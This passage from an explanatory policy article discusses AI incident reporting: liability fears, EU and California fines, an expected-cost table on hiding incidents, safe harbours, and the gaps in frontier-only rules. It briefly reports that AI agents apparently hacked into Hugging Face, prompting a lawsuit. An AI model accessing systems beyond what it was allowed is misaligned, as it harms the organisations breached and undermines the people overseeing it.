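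The fear of liability that McGregor described applies to official reports too. Hoefer notes that a candid report could also help regulators and prosecutors, because it shows when the company knew of a failure. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a lawsuit asked a court to stop its agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI said the case had no merit.

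The risk of criminal liability seems smaller, at least in the United States. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acted on its own.

Fines are meant to make failing to report an incident more expensive than reporting it. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the EU's maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's maximum is $1 million per event, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

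To see why the difference matters, suppose a company with a turnover of $10 billion expects that reporting an incident would add $5 million to its legal costs, and thinks regulators have a 20% chance of discovering the incident if the company hides it.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine for hiding the incident | Expected legal cost of reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | $5 million |
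| 3% of turnover, or $300 million | $60 million | $5 million |

Hiding the incident costs much less under the smaller fine. The example leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if the truth comes out, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. Still, a low cap on fines gives companies a weak incentive to report borderline cases.

GovAI recommends piloting a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The European Commission's reporting template for powerful models offers a limited form of this protection. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But this doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in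 the report as evidence. A stronger safe harbour could prevent that, but it would also make it harder for victims to prove their case. A reasonable compromise would protect the company's analysis of its mistakes while letting victims obtain the underlying logs.

### What frontier-only rules miss

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law covers too few systems. The law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, but an agent's danger also depends on where people deploy it, which tools it can use and how freely it can act. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the model's developer may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to every party from the developer to the organisation that uses the system.

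The California and New York laws cover only frontier models. The model behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was not one, and neither are most systems that score loan applicants or match faces for the police. Both states could report zero incidents in a year when such systems harmed thousands of people.

However, the state laws were written to warn of catastrophes, so it is reasonable to start with the few companies whose models are most capable. Requiring every business that uses AI to file detailed reports would be expensive, and regulators might receive more reports than they could read. The Future Society's experts favoured duties that increase with severity, with compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. A small firm could then send a short report of a serious harm, while a frontier developer would also have to preserve logs and admit investigators.
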